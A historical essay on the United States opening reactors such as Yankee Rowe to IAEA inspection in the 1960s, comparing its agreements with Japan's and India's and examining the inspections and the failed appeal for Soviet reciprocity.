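The remaining clauses caused the United States little trouble. Under the 1962 agreement each side paid its own costs, but the Agency had to pay for any equipment, lodging and transport that the United States provided for its inspectors. Under the 1964 agreement the Agency paid its own expenses and any others it requested in writing. Both agreements required American consent before the Agency could pass on what it learned, though the second allowed it to publish summaries of what it was safeguarding. Only the 1962 agreement required the Agency to compensate the United States for any damage its inspectors caused.

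If negotiation failed to settle a dispute, either side could take it to three arbitrators, whose decision was binding. Each side chose one arbitrator, and those two chose the third. If a side failed to name its arbitrator within thirty days, the President of the International Court of Justice could do so. Many governments avoid this kind of commitment, and on paper it made the American promise legally enforceable for as long as the agreement lasted.

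### A "permanent arrangement" of five years

Adrian Fisher, the American delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks, announced the Yankee offer on 5 March 1964. The following week, TIME paraphrased Fisher as saying that inspection at Rowe would be "a permanent arrangement", and quoted his words "whether or not other states reciprocate".

Fisher did not use it. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Second Meeting* (1964), he says that the United States will invite inspection of Yankee whether or not other states reciprocate, but he does not say how long the inspections would continue. The magazine seems to have mistaken an offer that did not depend on what the Soviet Union did for one that had no time limit.

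A permanent arrangement would also have been hard to reconcile with the Agency's own rules. Under the 1961 document, an agreement with a state that volunteered its plants had to be, in the IAEA's words, "made for a specified period". The June 1964 agreement was for five years, and either side could end it sooner on six months' notice. Unless the parties extended it, inspection at Yankee would stop by August 1969.

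The 1964 agreement ran for five years, but the United States could end it at any time with six months' notice. The 1962 agreement had no such clause, so the United States was bound to keep the Brookhaven and Piqua reactors open to inspection for two years. A government might understandably want the right to withdraw when it was opening a large, privately owned station for the first time, but the clause made the 1964 agreement a weaker commitment than its length suggests.

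### What happened to the plutonium afterwards

When the agreement ended, plutonium made at Yankee could leave safeguards. The American promise applied "during the term of this Agreement", and the Agency's duty to inspect covered the same period. After that, no clause prevented the United States from using the plutonium, or any substitute it had put under inspection, in weapons. The 1962 text explicitly ends safeguards when the agreement ends.

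Yankee might have produced more than 500 kilograms of plutonium over the full five years, which was little compared with the American arsenal. But an arrangement that let a country take back that much plutonium on a fixed date would not have worked as a safeguard if the country had promised never to make a bomb.

The change from the first agreement to the second had a similar but smaller effect. The second agreement covered material "produced during the term of this Agreement", meaning from August 1964. Nothing in it covered plutonium that the reactors had made under the first agreement and that had already been removed from them. Unless the two sides agreed an extension, there was also a two-month gap, because the first agreement's two-year term ended on 1 June 1964 and the second began on 1 August.

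Inspectors in a field laboratory can practise on plutonium whatever happens to it later. But the short term weakened the offer as an answer to Bhabha's demand for equal safeguards, because it provided only limited equality, for a period the United States could cut short.

### What the Board could do about a breach

The 1962 agreement has no clause on breaches. It refers to the principles of Article XII of the Statute, which deals with safeguards. It also requires the United States to carry out Board decisions immediately if the Board so orders, even while a dispute is going to arbitration.

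The 1962 agreement also borrows a definition that does not fit. It describes safeguards as measures to prevent "diversion", and takes the meaning of that word from the rules of 1961. Under those rules, according to the IAEA, diversion is the misuse by a "recipient State" of things that the Agency has supplied. The Agency had supplied nothing to these four reactors, so on a literal reading nothing the United States did with them could have counted as diversion. An arbitrator would probably have disregarded this, because the American promise does not contain the word. In 1964 the drafters dropped "diversion" from the list of borrowed definitions and wrote that safeguards were to ensure that the reactors and materials were not used for any military purpose.

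Under the second agreement, if the Board found that the United States had not complied, the Board had to call on it to correct the breach at once and had to make any appropriate reports. If the United States did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board could suspend the Agency's duty to apply safeguards for as long as the Agency could not apply them effectively. The Board could also take the measures in the Statute, which were to stop assistance to the offending state, call for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member.

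Against the United States these measures would have had little effect:

- The Agency had given the reactors no assistance, so it had none to stop. The United States had itself pledged by far the most nuclear material to the Agency.
- For the same reason there was nothing to send back.
- Suspending American membership would have hurt the Agency at least as much as the United States.
- Suspending safeguards would have freed a government that was breaking its promise from the inspectors it was trying to evade. The clause makes sense as protection for the Agency, which should not vouch for material it cannot check, but it is no punishment.

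The remaining deterrent was publicity, because the Statute required the Board to report non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations. The United States could veto action in the Security Council, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from publicising the report. The United States had made the offer to persuade other countries to accept inspectors, and being caught in a violation would have defeated that purpose. The risk of exposure was probably a stronger restraint than anything in the agreement, but only as long as Washington cared about the example it set.

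Hosmer asked in 1962 whether a country that led the spread of peaceful atomic energy should not be exempt from suspicion. Smyth told him that this was perfectly logical, but that "situations are not always decided on a logical ground". He added that he had never really understood the objection to inspection, because a prudent manager would want an outsider to check his records anyway. That is a reasonable view of the burden on a reactor's owner, but it leaves out the consequences of failing an inspection, which differed greatly from country to country.

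### The terms that Japan accepted

Japan is a useful comparison because it signed an agreement under the same rules on 23 September 1963, after the first American agreement and before the second. The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), held in "The World and Japan" Database, transferred to the Agency the inspections that the United States had carried out under a bilateral agreement of 1958.

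| | United States, 1962 | United States, 1964 | Japan, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | One or two years | Five years | Four years |
| Early exit | No clause | Six months' notice | Six months' notice |
| Coverage | Four reactors and their material | Four reactors and their material | American supplies, what they produce, and plants while they handle it |
| Research exemption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving material to an uninspected plant at home | Yes, with a substitute | Yes, with a substitute and approval promised | No provision |
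| Confidentiality | American consent | American consent, except for summaries | Consent of the state concerned |
| Inspection costs | Mostly each side its own | Agency | Agency |
| After the agreement ends | No inspection | No inspection | American inspection rights return |

On routine matters, Japan's terms were much the same as the American ones. Japan had to keep the same kinds of records and send in the same kinds of reports. The Agency paid for the inspections, kept what it learned confidential and went to arbitration over disputes. A few of Japan's terms were more favourable. It could exempt reactors of less than 3 thermal megawatts, up to a total of 6, and if the Agency disputed its plutonium figures, the parties had to agree on the correction. So the American claim to have accepted the procedures it recommended to others was largely true of the day-to-day work.

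The larger differences were in coverage. The United States listed four reactors, and the rest of its industry stayed closed to inspectors. In Japan, safeguards followed the American material. Even a Japanese factory with no American equipment came under safeguards while it processed American uranium. The American agreements let the United States send material to an uninspected plant if it provided a substitute, but Japan had no such option for its own plants. It could send material for processing to another country or to an uninspected plant in the United States, on conditions that the Agency approved.

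In its agreement with Japan, the United States also promised not to use plutonium it received from Japanese reactors for any military purpose. Here too it could substitute other material, and inspectors would then have access to the substitute instead of the Japanese plutonium. This shows that the right to substitute was a standing American requirement, not just part of the offer to open American reactors.

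Ending the 1963 agreement with Japan would have had a very different effect from ending Yankee's, though its term of four years with six months' notice makes it seem as easy to end. The United States had only suspended its own inspection rights, and only for items on the Agency's list. If Japan had given notice, American inspectors could have returned, and the promise of peaceful use in the bilateral agreement would still have applied. The parties instead extended the agreement by a protocol, which the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) lists as circulated in February 1968. The preamble to the successor agreement, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, records that a new bilateral agreement of that month again required Japan to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes.

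The penalties in the Statute also affected the two countries differently, hardly touching the United States but posing a serious threat to Japan. The Board could have assistance cut off and call on the United States to demand its equipment and materials back. A Japanese utility that had planned on American fuel could then lose its supply.

India was dependent in the same way, but for longer, over the Tarapur power station. James Ramey of the Atomic Energy Commission described the deal to a congressional subcommittee in September 1963 (hearings in Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). The United States would commit to selling India the station's enriched uranium for 25 years, and India would commit to buying it. American safeguards would apply until the Agency took over. The two governments had agreed in principle to ask the Agency to do so once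 it had suitable rules for large reactors. If they could not agree on the terms of the handover, either could end the whole agreement.

India would then have had no inspectors at Tarapur, but also no agreed supply of fuel for its two reactors there. The United States could close Yankee to inspectors on six months' notice and keep running it on the same fuel.

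## What the inspectors did at Brookhaven, Piqua, Rowe and West Valley

The Agency's inspectors began work at the American reactors in 1962. Until then, delegates in Vienna had relied mostly on forecasts when they argued about how much trouble inspectors would cause plant operators. The visits provided something to check those forecasts against. The evidence is limited throughout because the Agency showed its inspection results only to the Board and to staff who needed them. Outsiders learned about the visits mainly from American officials, who wanted inspection to look easy.

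### Visits allowed and visits made

John Hall, an assistant general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave Congress the number of inspections in a letter dated 11 May 1965, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed with its hearings. The table lists his figures alongside the limits and reporting schedule in the agreement the IAEA published in 1962.

| Reactor | Heat output, megawatts | Routine inspections allowed a year | Routine reports due a year | Inspections made by May 1965 |
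|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven graphite | 20 | At any time | 12 | 7 |
| Brookhaven medical | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Argonne boiling water | 40 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Piqua | 45.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Yankee (from August 1964) | 600 | At any time | Not in the 1962 schedule | 3 |

In all, the IAEA made 23 inspections in just under three years. Inspectors visited the medical reactor and Piqua about as often as the limit allowed. At Argonne they made three of the four visits allowed during its one-year term. They could enter the graphite reactor whenever they liked, but went about once every five months. They inspected Yankee three times in its first nine months, a rate of four a year, although the rules would have let them stay there permanently.

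Reports were due more often than inspectors visited. In the first year the United States had to send the Agency 20 routine reports on four reactors, 12 of them on the graphite reactor.

The burden looks light from these numbers, but that is partly because the Agency had so few inspectors. A larger inspectorate might have used its right of access at Yankee much more. At the hearing, Smyth listed the nationalities of eleven inspectors: one each from Argentina, Australia, Britain, Burma, Hungary, Japan, Pakistan, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United States and Yugoslavia. A State Department statement at the same hearing put the number of authorised inspectors at nine. They also had to cover other countries, and Myron Kratzer of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the Agency had by then inspected some 20 facilities in 11 countries. Smyth said that the staff needed strengthening and lacked accountants.

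Burma, Hungary, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had all voted against the rules in 1960, and each now had a national among the inspectors. The inspectors' nationalities mattered to governments that feared harassment. A questioner at the hearing said the Israeli press had reported a worry that hostile Agency officials might propose one unacceptable inspector after another, so that Israel would embarrass itself by refusing them. Smyth answered that the Agency sounded out each country informally beforehand and tried to send people the country would regard as neutral. Countries could still formally refuse an inspector as a last resort.

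### What an inspector checked

According to the IAEA's 1960 summary of the procedure, inspectors checked before a reactor started up that the builders had followed the approved design. They then carried out the audits and measurements that the 1961 rules required.

The Atomic Energy Commission described such visits in more detail in a paper of July 1965, which the Joint Committee printed. The paper is about American inspectors working abroad under bilateral agreements. But the United States had adopted the Agency's principles and procedures for that work, as Downing records, so the Agency's own inspectors probably worked in much the same way. At a reactor the Americans would:

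1. compare the reactor's accounts with the country's central records and with the Commission's own, and ask about any difference or unusually large loss;
2. count the fresh fuel elements (the sealed assemblies that hold the uranium), match their serial numbers to the shipping papers, and scan some of them with a gamma-ray spectrometer;
3. count the spent elements in the storage pool and look for Cerenkov radiation, a blue glow in the water around strongly radioactive fuel;
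4. estimate the reactor's power and check its operating records;
5. watch the staff calibrate the instruments.

The spectrometer picks out gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235. An inspector can compare their strength with that from a similar sample of known content to tell whether a fuel element holds as much uranium-235 as recorded. In the pool, the staff could raise a spent element towards the surface while the inspector watched the radiation reading climb. An unused element or a steel dummy would not produce that rise.

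The core of a running reactor was harder to check. At a research reactor in an open pool, the inspector could look down through the water and count the fuel elements. At a closed reactor, he had to calculate the reactor's power from the flow of the cooling water and how much it warmed as it passed through, and then estimate the plutonium from the power.

In its paper, the Commission admitted two defects in this estimate. The amount of plutonium produced cannot be calculated precisely from power readings, and the operator controls the meters. Tamper-proof meters would fix only the second problem, and the Commission had not found them easy to make. It saw more promise in simpler devices that would show whether someone had removed the reactor's cover. Yankee was a pressurised-water reactor, whose core sits inside a closed steel vessel, so an inspector who knew the vessel had stayed shut would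 know the fuel was still inside.

A thief at a power station also faces physical obstacles. In *Arms Control Agreements*, a study begun under an ACDA contract, Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968) point out that spent fuel has to cool for months before anyone can handle it safely and that the plutonium has to be extracted at another plant. An operator could instead secretly put extra uranium in the reactor and remove it after irradiation. Wainhouse and colleagues thought the operating data would do much to expose this, and that the quantities would be small.

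### A visit without notice

Inspectors made two of their first three inspections at Yankee without warning the government or the plant's managers. Surprise visits are useful because an operator who knows the date can borrow fuel from another site to cover a shortage, or put off an irregular job until the inspector has left.

On the latest visit before the April 1965 hearing, an Argentinian inspector arrived alone at the Yankee plant one morning. The plant told the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the right to send an escort but did not. When a congressman asked how such visits went, Smyth said he did not know what had happened after the inspector arrived, and Kratzer did not know either. Their answers suggest that neither had heard of trouble at Yankee. Asked about the Agency's inspections in general, Smyth said he knew of no problems in gaining entry.

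The Commission's staff normally accompanied the inspectors. Kratzer said they went to see how the Agency worked and pick up ideas, not out of mistrust. Their presence also made most of these visits partly joint exercises between two bodies that wanted the same result, and an inspector in a suspicious country could not expect that kind of help.

### The 200-gram rule at Yankee

Under the 1961 rules, visits had to be frequent enough to keep the measuring error between them to at most 0.2 kilograms. The Commission's paper gave the aim as detecting the diversion of 200 grams between inspections. The two are connected because an inspector cannot tell a theft smaller than the measuring error from the error itself.

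If a reactor makes P kilograms of plutonium a year and the fractional error in measuring it is e, then n evenly spaced visits leave a possible error of eP/n between visits. Keeping that to 0.2 kilograms requires

n = eP / 0.2

If Yankee's output were 100 kilograms a year and the measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, the error would be 1 kilogram a year, and five visits a year would keep it to 0.2 kilograms per visit. With the 4 per cent error implied by the 1961 table, the same limit would require 20 visits a year.

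The inspectors came about four times a year. Yankee made some 25 kilograms in three months, so four visits a year would satisfy the rule only if the measurements were accurate to within 0.8 per cent, which is unlikely given what the Commission wrote about power readings.

The error in estimating how much plutonium the fuel contains matters less than it seems to, because anyone who wanted plutonium from Yankee would have to take whole fuel elements, which an inspector can count exactly. An inspector who found every numbered element in the core or the pool could be fairly sure that the plutonium was there too, even if he could not say to within a kilogram how much there was.

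At plants that open the fuel, the percentage error in measurement matters a great deal, and more frequent visits have a limited effect. A meter that always reads 1 per cent low misses 1 kilogram in every 100, however often an inspector reads it. Frequent visits would give him the figures sooner, but the yearly shortfall would be the same, and over six years it would add up to the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Random errors are easier to deal with because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel over many measurements. A steady theft always shows as a shortage, so inspectors who add up their results over a long period can find a loss too small to notice in any one interval.

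### West Valley

When Yankee's spent fuel had to be reprocessed, the United States sent it to a new commercial plant at West Valley, New York, and let the inspectors follow it there, although it had the right to substitute other plutonium.

The West Valley plant seems to have belonged to Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc., although the IAEA's own magazine attributed it to the Yankee Atomic Electric Company. The magazine's article, *More Experience in Safeguards*, says Yankee Atomic built the plant, at a cost of $32 million, as the world's first privately owned reprocessing plant. But Wainhouse and colleagues describe it as the plant of Nuclear Fuel Services, and American licensing papers agree. The Division of Materials Licensing's *Acid Waste Storage Tanks 8D-3 and 8D-4* records that Nuclear Fuel Services asked in December 1967 to use new waste tanks at the site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's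 much later *Meeting Summary* still names it as the licensee. Yankee Atomic's founders had set it up to design, build and run the reactor at Rowe, according to the plant history published by Yankee Rowe. It was a customer at West Valley, and the magazine probably confused the customer with the owner.

The Board extended its rules to reprocessing plants in 1966. According to Wainhouse and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that same year to let the Agency inspect West Valley. They add that the Commission made this choice because the technology was already public. The Commission then had Nuclear Fuel Services write a manual of safeguards procedures for its own plant, as a research project. The company finished the manual in February 1967, and the Agency settled its procedures in later discussions.

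The inspectors arrived at West Valley on 27 July 1967, twelve days before the plant started processing the safeguarded fuel, and left on 23 September, according to *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y* (1968) by Sharpe, who worked for the Agency in Vienna. Downing, of the Atomic Energy Commission, counts ten inspectors, as do Wainhouse and colleagues, while the IAEA counts eleven people of nine nationalities. Either figure roughly equals the Agency's whole inspectorate two years earlier.

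According to Sharpe, the inspectors had two tasks. They had to determine independently how much safeguarded material went into the process, how much came out as product and how much the plant lost in its waste. They also had to watch to make sure that all the spent fuel entered the process and that plutonium left only by the official exits.

Neither task was like work at a reactor. Once the plant has dissolved the fuel, inspectors can no longer count numbered objects. Much of the process took place in cells behind concrete walls five feet thick, where the staff handled everything by remote control. The inspectors therefore relied on samples and chemical analysis, and on a balance of what went in against what came out:

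material entering = material leaving + material still in the plant + normal losses

The incoming plutonium on the left is harder to measure than the terms on the right. Nobody can analyse an unopened spent fuel rod accurately, so the figure at the time relied on the reactor's design and operating record. This is one reason inspections of the Yankee reactor at Rowe and the West Valley reprocessing plant made each other more useful. Inspectors could use the reactor's records to estimate how much plutonium should appear, and the reprocessing plant gave them their first chance to check.

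The "material still in the plant" is a separate problem because solution and solids stick to pipes and tanks. The government's weapons plants at Hanford and Savannah River ran almost continuously, and their operators cleaned out the equipment only about once a year. West Valley normally stopped after 25 or 30 days to account for its material, and visitors could see most of its operations and draw samples at every stage. According to Wainhouse and colleagues, the company designed it this way because it had to keep each customer's material separate. The Agency took advantage of the layout in its procedures, which included many samples and Polaroid photographs of important operations.

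The plant's accounts were accurate to within 2 per cent of the material passing through. In the example of Yankee's 100 kilograms a year, that is 2 kilograms of separated plutonium, ten times what the rule for reactors allowed between visits. Wainhouse and colleagues thought this was not fully satisfactory, and relied partly on the inspectors' observation and partly on the fact that repeated losses tended to show up as a bias in the accounts.

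Sharpe also noted that the agreement covered the plutonium Yankee had made but not the uranium in the same fuel, except where inspectors needed to follow the uranium to keep track of the plutonium. He called this restriction unnatural and artificial for a wider system. It also weakened the check on the plutonium. Wainhouse and colleagues point out that each substance in the process should balance separately, and that a gap in the uranium figures would be a reason to investigate even if the plutonium figures looked right.

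### Burden, cost and secrets

Judging by the 1965 hearings and the 1967 operation, inspection was a heavier burden at a reprocessing plant than at a reactor. Reactor inspection meant regular reports and a few visits a year, one of them by a single man. At the reprocessing plant, about ten outsiders spent eight weeks taking samples and photographs to cover one customer's fuel. Governments that planned reprocessing plants therefore had better grounds for complaint than those that only wanted to run power stations.

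The best figures from an operator come from R. P. Wischow, who directed research at Nuclear Fuel Services when the company studied the question. He and W. A. Rodger summarised the results at a symposium at Argonne in June 1967. According to Wainhouse and colleagues, the study estimated that covering the plant's entire production would take 18 resident inspectors and $500,000 a year, which Wainhouse and colleagues put at no more than 5 per cent of the plant's operating costs. An earlier study by the Vitro Corporation had estimated 29 inspectors and more than $1 million a year for a smaller group of reactors and reprocessing plants, or 15 to 20 per cent of operating costs.

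The gap arose mainly because Vitro expected the Agency to keep a complete second set of accounts, while Wischow and Rodger expected it to check the company's accounts, which customers already had an interest in keeping honest. They also thought the plant would need fewer inspectors if the Agency were already inspecting the factories and reactors on either side of it in the fuel cycle, since inspectors could check the records at each site against the others.

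The same paper comes closest to a complaint by an operator. Wischow and Rodger advised against much more physical surveillance, because a large number of observers would get in the way of the work and quarrel with the managers, and because enough qualified people would be hard to find. They gave this warning a month before the Agency's team arrived, so it was a forecast, as was their cost estimate. Both came from a company that hoped to make money from a plant open to inspection.

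Fewer accounts were written afterwards. *Effect of International Atomic Energy Agency Inspections at Selected United States Facilities* (Lang and Colsmann, 1978) covers the inspections from the sites' point of view. Raymond Lang of the Department of Energy and Paul Colsmann of Brookhaven wrote it with people who had dealt with the inspectors. The abstract lists as subjects the reactors at Brookhaven, Piqua and Argonne, and some fuel at Argonne that was still under inspection, but gives no conclusion about the effect at any of them.

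All the witnesses at the 1965 hearings were government officials, and Yankee's owners did not testify. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded in its paper that safeguards need not interfere unduly with a plant's design or operation, or add significantly to the price of its electricity. It also conceded that inspectors had so far worked only on a limited scale. The conclusion looks reasonable for reactors, and the lack of any known protest from Rowe or Piqua supports it. But American operators had less reason to protest than German ones would have, since the Agency paid for its own inspections and no foreign competitor was escaping them.

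The American experience is weak evidence on whether inspections expose trade secrets, because the United States picked sites where secrecy mattered little. The boundaries drawn at Brookhaven kept inspectors out of the neighbouring laboratory, and the process at West Valley was public knowledge. The Commission argued that a company selling reactors abroad must assume that its customers can study them, so an inspector learns little that a buyer could not. That was a fair argument for an exported power station.

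The government took a different view where it had secrets to protect. In June 1964 it had outlined to the Geneva disarmament conference how inspectors might verify a halt in making material for weapons. According to Wainhouse and colleagues, inspectors at enrichment plants would stay at the perimeter, where they could measure the electricity and uranium going in and the uranium coming out. Wainhouse and colleagues went further and recommended that, perhaps for ten years, only rival nuclear powers should inspect such plants, not an international staff, to keep the technology from spreading. A German engineer worried about a new reactor design could have cited the government's outline as proof that Washington shared his fear.

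### Inspectors with nobody to catch

The American inspections could not measure how well the system would detect cheating, because the United States had no motive to cheat and there is no sign that its officials staged a diversion to test the inspectors.

The Commission's paper conceded that there was no clear technical answer to how effective safeguards were. Engineers could calculate the accuracy of each measurement, but this left out the value of watching the plant and the fear of exposure that might deter a government from diverting material. The paper concluded that preventing diversion was ultimately a political matter, and that a high chance of detection would probably deter nearly everyone.

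Wainhouse and colleagues doubted that a fixed routine could provide that chance. They thought an imaginative diverter would probably defeat a static system by falsifying the records, biasing the meters and adjusting the samples until everything agreed. They compared the problem with bank fraud, where one or two investigators repeatedly uncover embezzlement from a few well-chosen samples, although a statistician could easily prove that they had no reasonable chance of finding it.

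For enrichment plants, they suggested a test that would be hard to fake. Inspectors would feed in a quantity of uranium known only to them and predict how every flow, temperature and power reading should change. If the instruments did not respond as predicted, someone had tampered with them. A willing host like the United States would have been a good place to try such tests, since a failure there would have embarrassed nobody and shown the Agency where to improve.

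Smyth told the committee that the early years had been valuable for training inspectors and for finding problems that were hard to foresee, but that nearly all the reactors inspected so far had been small. He expected the real test to come over the next four or five years, as large power stations came under inspection. In 1965 Yankee was the only large power station the Agency had inspected, and its inspectors had not yet entered any reactor behind the Iron Curtain.

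## Reciprocity: the Yankee offer and the response of other nuclear powers

The United States had tried to get inspectors behind the Iron Curtain. When it offered Yankee in March 1964, it urged the Soviet Union to open a large reactor too. This was a bid for reciprocity, in which one state accepts inspection so that a rival will do the same. Bhabha and later the West Germans demanded equal treatment, a different aim that requires a state demanding inspection of others to bear the same procedures and burdens itself.

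The American offer can be judged by two aims. One is reciprocity, getting the rival to open its plants too, and the offer failed at this if no inspector entered a Soviet plant. The other is equal treatment of the countries being asked to admit inspectors. A German reactor builder who worried about the cost of inspection was better off if Yankee was inspected too, whatever the Soviet Union did. The aims can conflict, because a government that keeps its reactors closed until its rival agrees to inspection is meanwhile demanding that other countries accept inspections it refuses.

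In a message to the Geneva disarmament conference on 21 January 1964, President Johnson proposed that all transfers of nuclear material for peaceful purposes take place under international safeguards. He also asked the major nuclear powers to accept, in a growing number of their own peaceful plants, the same inspection they recommended to others.

### Geneva, 5 March 1964

Fisher explained the proposals to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament six weeks later. France had a seat but stayed away because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise, according to the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*. That left the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as the nuclear powers in the room. India also attended, as one of eight nonaligned members, so Fisher was addressing both the Soviet Union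 and some of the countries that objected to inspection.

Fisher began with what the United States had already done, according to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. It had agreements for nuclear cooperation with some 35 countries, had sent abroad nuclear material worth about $82.5 million, and had supplied reactors and critical assemblies (low-power experimental set-ups) in 24 countries, all under safeguards. The Agency was also inspecting three reactors in the United States. Fisher said that opening them had not reduced American sovereignty and that the system was not "onerous", because a prudent manager would set up the same controls anyway. When the Agency's Board discussed the draft rules in January 1960, Soviet-bloc speakers had called them "too onerous and detailed", according to a declassified account of the debate.

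He said that adding Yankee would help the Agency develop its methods at a large reactor and show that they worked, and would set an example to other nuclear powers. Inspection at Yankee would go ahead "whether or not other States reciprocate", but he urged them, and the Soviet Union in particular, to open large civil reactors of their own. If the Soviet Union did so, the two governments could discuss placing more plants under inspection.

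Fisher knew that some delegates would wonder what this had to do with the arms race, since he was offering to have peaceful reactors inspected, not to destroy weapons. He answered that civil nuclear programmes would spread, and that without safeguards they would spread the means of making bombs. This is a good reason to inspect countries without bombs, but it gave the Soviet Union no reason to open its own power stations, except to encourage others.

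Delegates said little about the offer that day. Sir Paul Mason, the British delegate, said he had listened with the greatest interest and that everyone would want to study the proposals, then turned to a quarrel with the Soviet foreign minister. Brazil's delegate called the peaceful use of atomic energy a very important subject and spoke about military budgets. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, made a long speech on military budgets and foreign troops without mentioning the reactor. TIME reported that he said outside the meeting, "You know this is a very difficult subject. We are very sensitive about controls."

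### Why Moscow refused

Washington could have predicted this answer. In the same weeks, according to what the Federation of American Scientists told its members, Johnson was suggesting that both governments cut military production and accept inspection of closed military plants and working peaceful ones. Fisher drafted a message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing inspection of some of the closed plants, but Johnson sent a less direct version. Editors' notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* describe the reply, which arrived on 2 March, three days before Fisher spoke in Geneva. Llewellyn Thompson, the American diplomat who received it, pointed out that it did not address inspection of closed plants. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said he had no further instructions, but that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament".

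Five days after Fisher's speech, the Bulgarian delegate, Lukanov, restated the doctrine in a wider argument about disarmament. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964), he complained that Western governments wanted to study how to verify a measure before agreeing on it. He said the two sides should first agree on what they wanted to achieve and then discuss how to check it.

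There is some logic in this, since the Soviet Union had not promised to stop making bombs. Inspectors at a Soviet power station would have had no promise to verify and would have seen things Moscow preferred to hide. Vasily Emelyanov, a senior Soviet atomic energy official, applied a similar idea to India in a private talk recorded in the papers of the Office of the Minister for Science. He thought it would be reasonable to ask India to accept controls that were not too onerous in the context of world disarmament, but said these were only his personal views.

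The doctrine did not stop the Soviet Union from supporting inspection of other countries. Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the Soviet delegate walked out of the Agency in 1961 over Eklund's election as Director General. The delegation returned the next year. In June 1963 Seaborg noted in his office diary that a stand taken at the Agency's Board reversed a very strong earlier position against safeguards. The surviving passage does not name the country, but the description fits the Soviet Union. The Board's February 1964 vote on large reactors was unanimous, and Fisher thanked the Soviet Union for its cooperation.

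This change came before the Yankee offer, so the offer cannot have caused it. Concern about West Germany is a more likely cause. According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet negotiators in talks on the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on keeping them out of German hands. The Soviet Union had good reason to want inspectors in West German reactors, and could have them there without admitting any itself.

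### With or without a condition

Before Fisher spoke on 5 March, the committee had been arguing about another kind of unilateral gesture, cuts in military spending. The United States and the Soviet Union had each made modest cuts, and the Soviet Union wanted the committee to urge other states to follow this "mutual example". Blusztajn, the Polish delegate, argued that steps a country takes on its own can prepare the way for an agreement. Burns, for Canada, replied that mutual example "can and does work both ways", and that the arms race was itself a case of it. A government that cuts its budget on its own can raise it again when it feels threatened. Other governments also need to know what a cut means in soldiers, tanks and missiles before they can respond to it.

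Blusztajn's reasoning supports offering a reactor for inspection unconditionally. By opening Yankee and asking for nothing in return, the United States would show that it was serious about inspection and make it harder for others to claim that inspection was intolerable. Part of Burns's criticism does not apply here, because an international agency can say whether it has been let into a reactor, whereas nobody could be sure what a published budget left out. His point about reversibility still applies, since the United States could end the Yankee inspections with six months' notice.

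The argument against an unconditional offer is that it gives away a bargaining chip. If the Soviet Union wanted American plants inspected, it should have had to open its own in return, and it had one less reason to do so once Yankee was open.

The choice between them depends on a few quantities. Let d be what the United States gained from inspection at Yankee whatever Moscow did, such as training for the inspectors and a better case to put to its allies. Let c be the cost, and v the value of getting inspectors into a Soviet reactor. If p is the chance that the Soviet Union opens a reactor after an unconditional offer, and q the chance that it does so when Yankee depends on it, the two offers are worth:

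unconditional offer = d − c + pv

conditional offer = q(d − c + v)

The unconditional offer is better by

(1 − q)(d − c) + (p − q)v

If inspecting Yankee was worthwhile in itself, d is larger than c. Holding the reactor back then makes sense only if the condition makes Soviet agreement much more likely, so that q is well above p. If Moscow would have refused either way, p and q are both zero and the unconditional offer is better by d − c.

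The events of 1964 suggest that q was close to zero. Fisher had held back the other American plants as an inducement, and the Soviet Union showed no interest in them. It is hard to see why it would have made a concession for Yankee when it would not make one for the others. This is weak evidence, since Fisher had promised only to "discuss the possibility" of opening more plants, and we don't know how Moscow would have responded to a firm list. But inspection of Yankee was probably worth little to the Soviet government, because it could reveal so little about American weapons.

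The United States also proposed that both sides stop making nuclear material for weapons, a far more substantial bargain than opening a civil reactor, but this needed Soviet agreement. Burns reminded the committee that the United States had said it was ready to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade material, worth about $720 million, to peaceful uses. The proposal failed in the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* attributes the failure partly to the proposal's role in Cold War propaganda, and adds that neither side let diplomacy override its military plans.

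Propaganda may well have been part of the Yankee offer's appeal too. Washington already knew of Dobrynin's remark when Fisher urged Moscow to reciprocate, and a Soviet refusal would make the United States look good. But the United States still let the inspectors into Yankee after the Soviet Union refused, which it had no need to do if it wanted only propaganda.

TIME thought the main purpose of the Yankee offer was to draw the Soviet Union into international inspection. On that view, the offer had failed by the end of the week. Fisher had put training the inspectors first among its purposes, and the offer achieved that.

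American officials did not make Soviet reciprocity a condition of their next plans either. On 20 May 1964, eleven weeks after Fisher had asked Moscow to open a reactor, William Foster, the director of Fisher's agency, ACDA, proposed two alternative treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under both, according to the U.S. State Department, non-nuclear nations would accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful activities. The summary of his proposal mentions no such duty for the nuclear powers.

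### The offers that followed

Britain was the first nuclear power to follow the American example, opening its Bradwell power station in Essex to IAEA inspectors in the mid-1960s. Like Yankee, Bradwell was a large working station, but its two reactors were gas-cooled and burned natural uranium, so the inspectors gained experience with a second type of power reactor.

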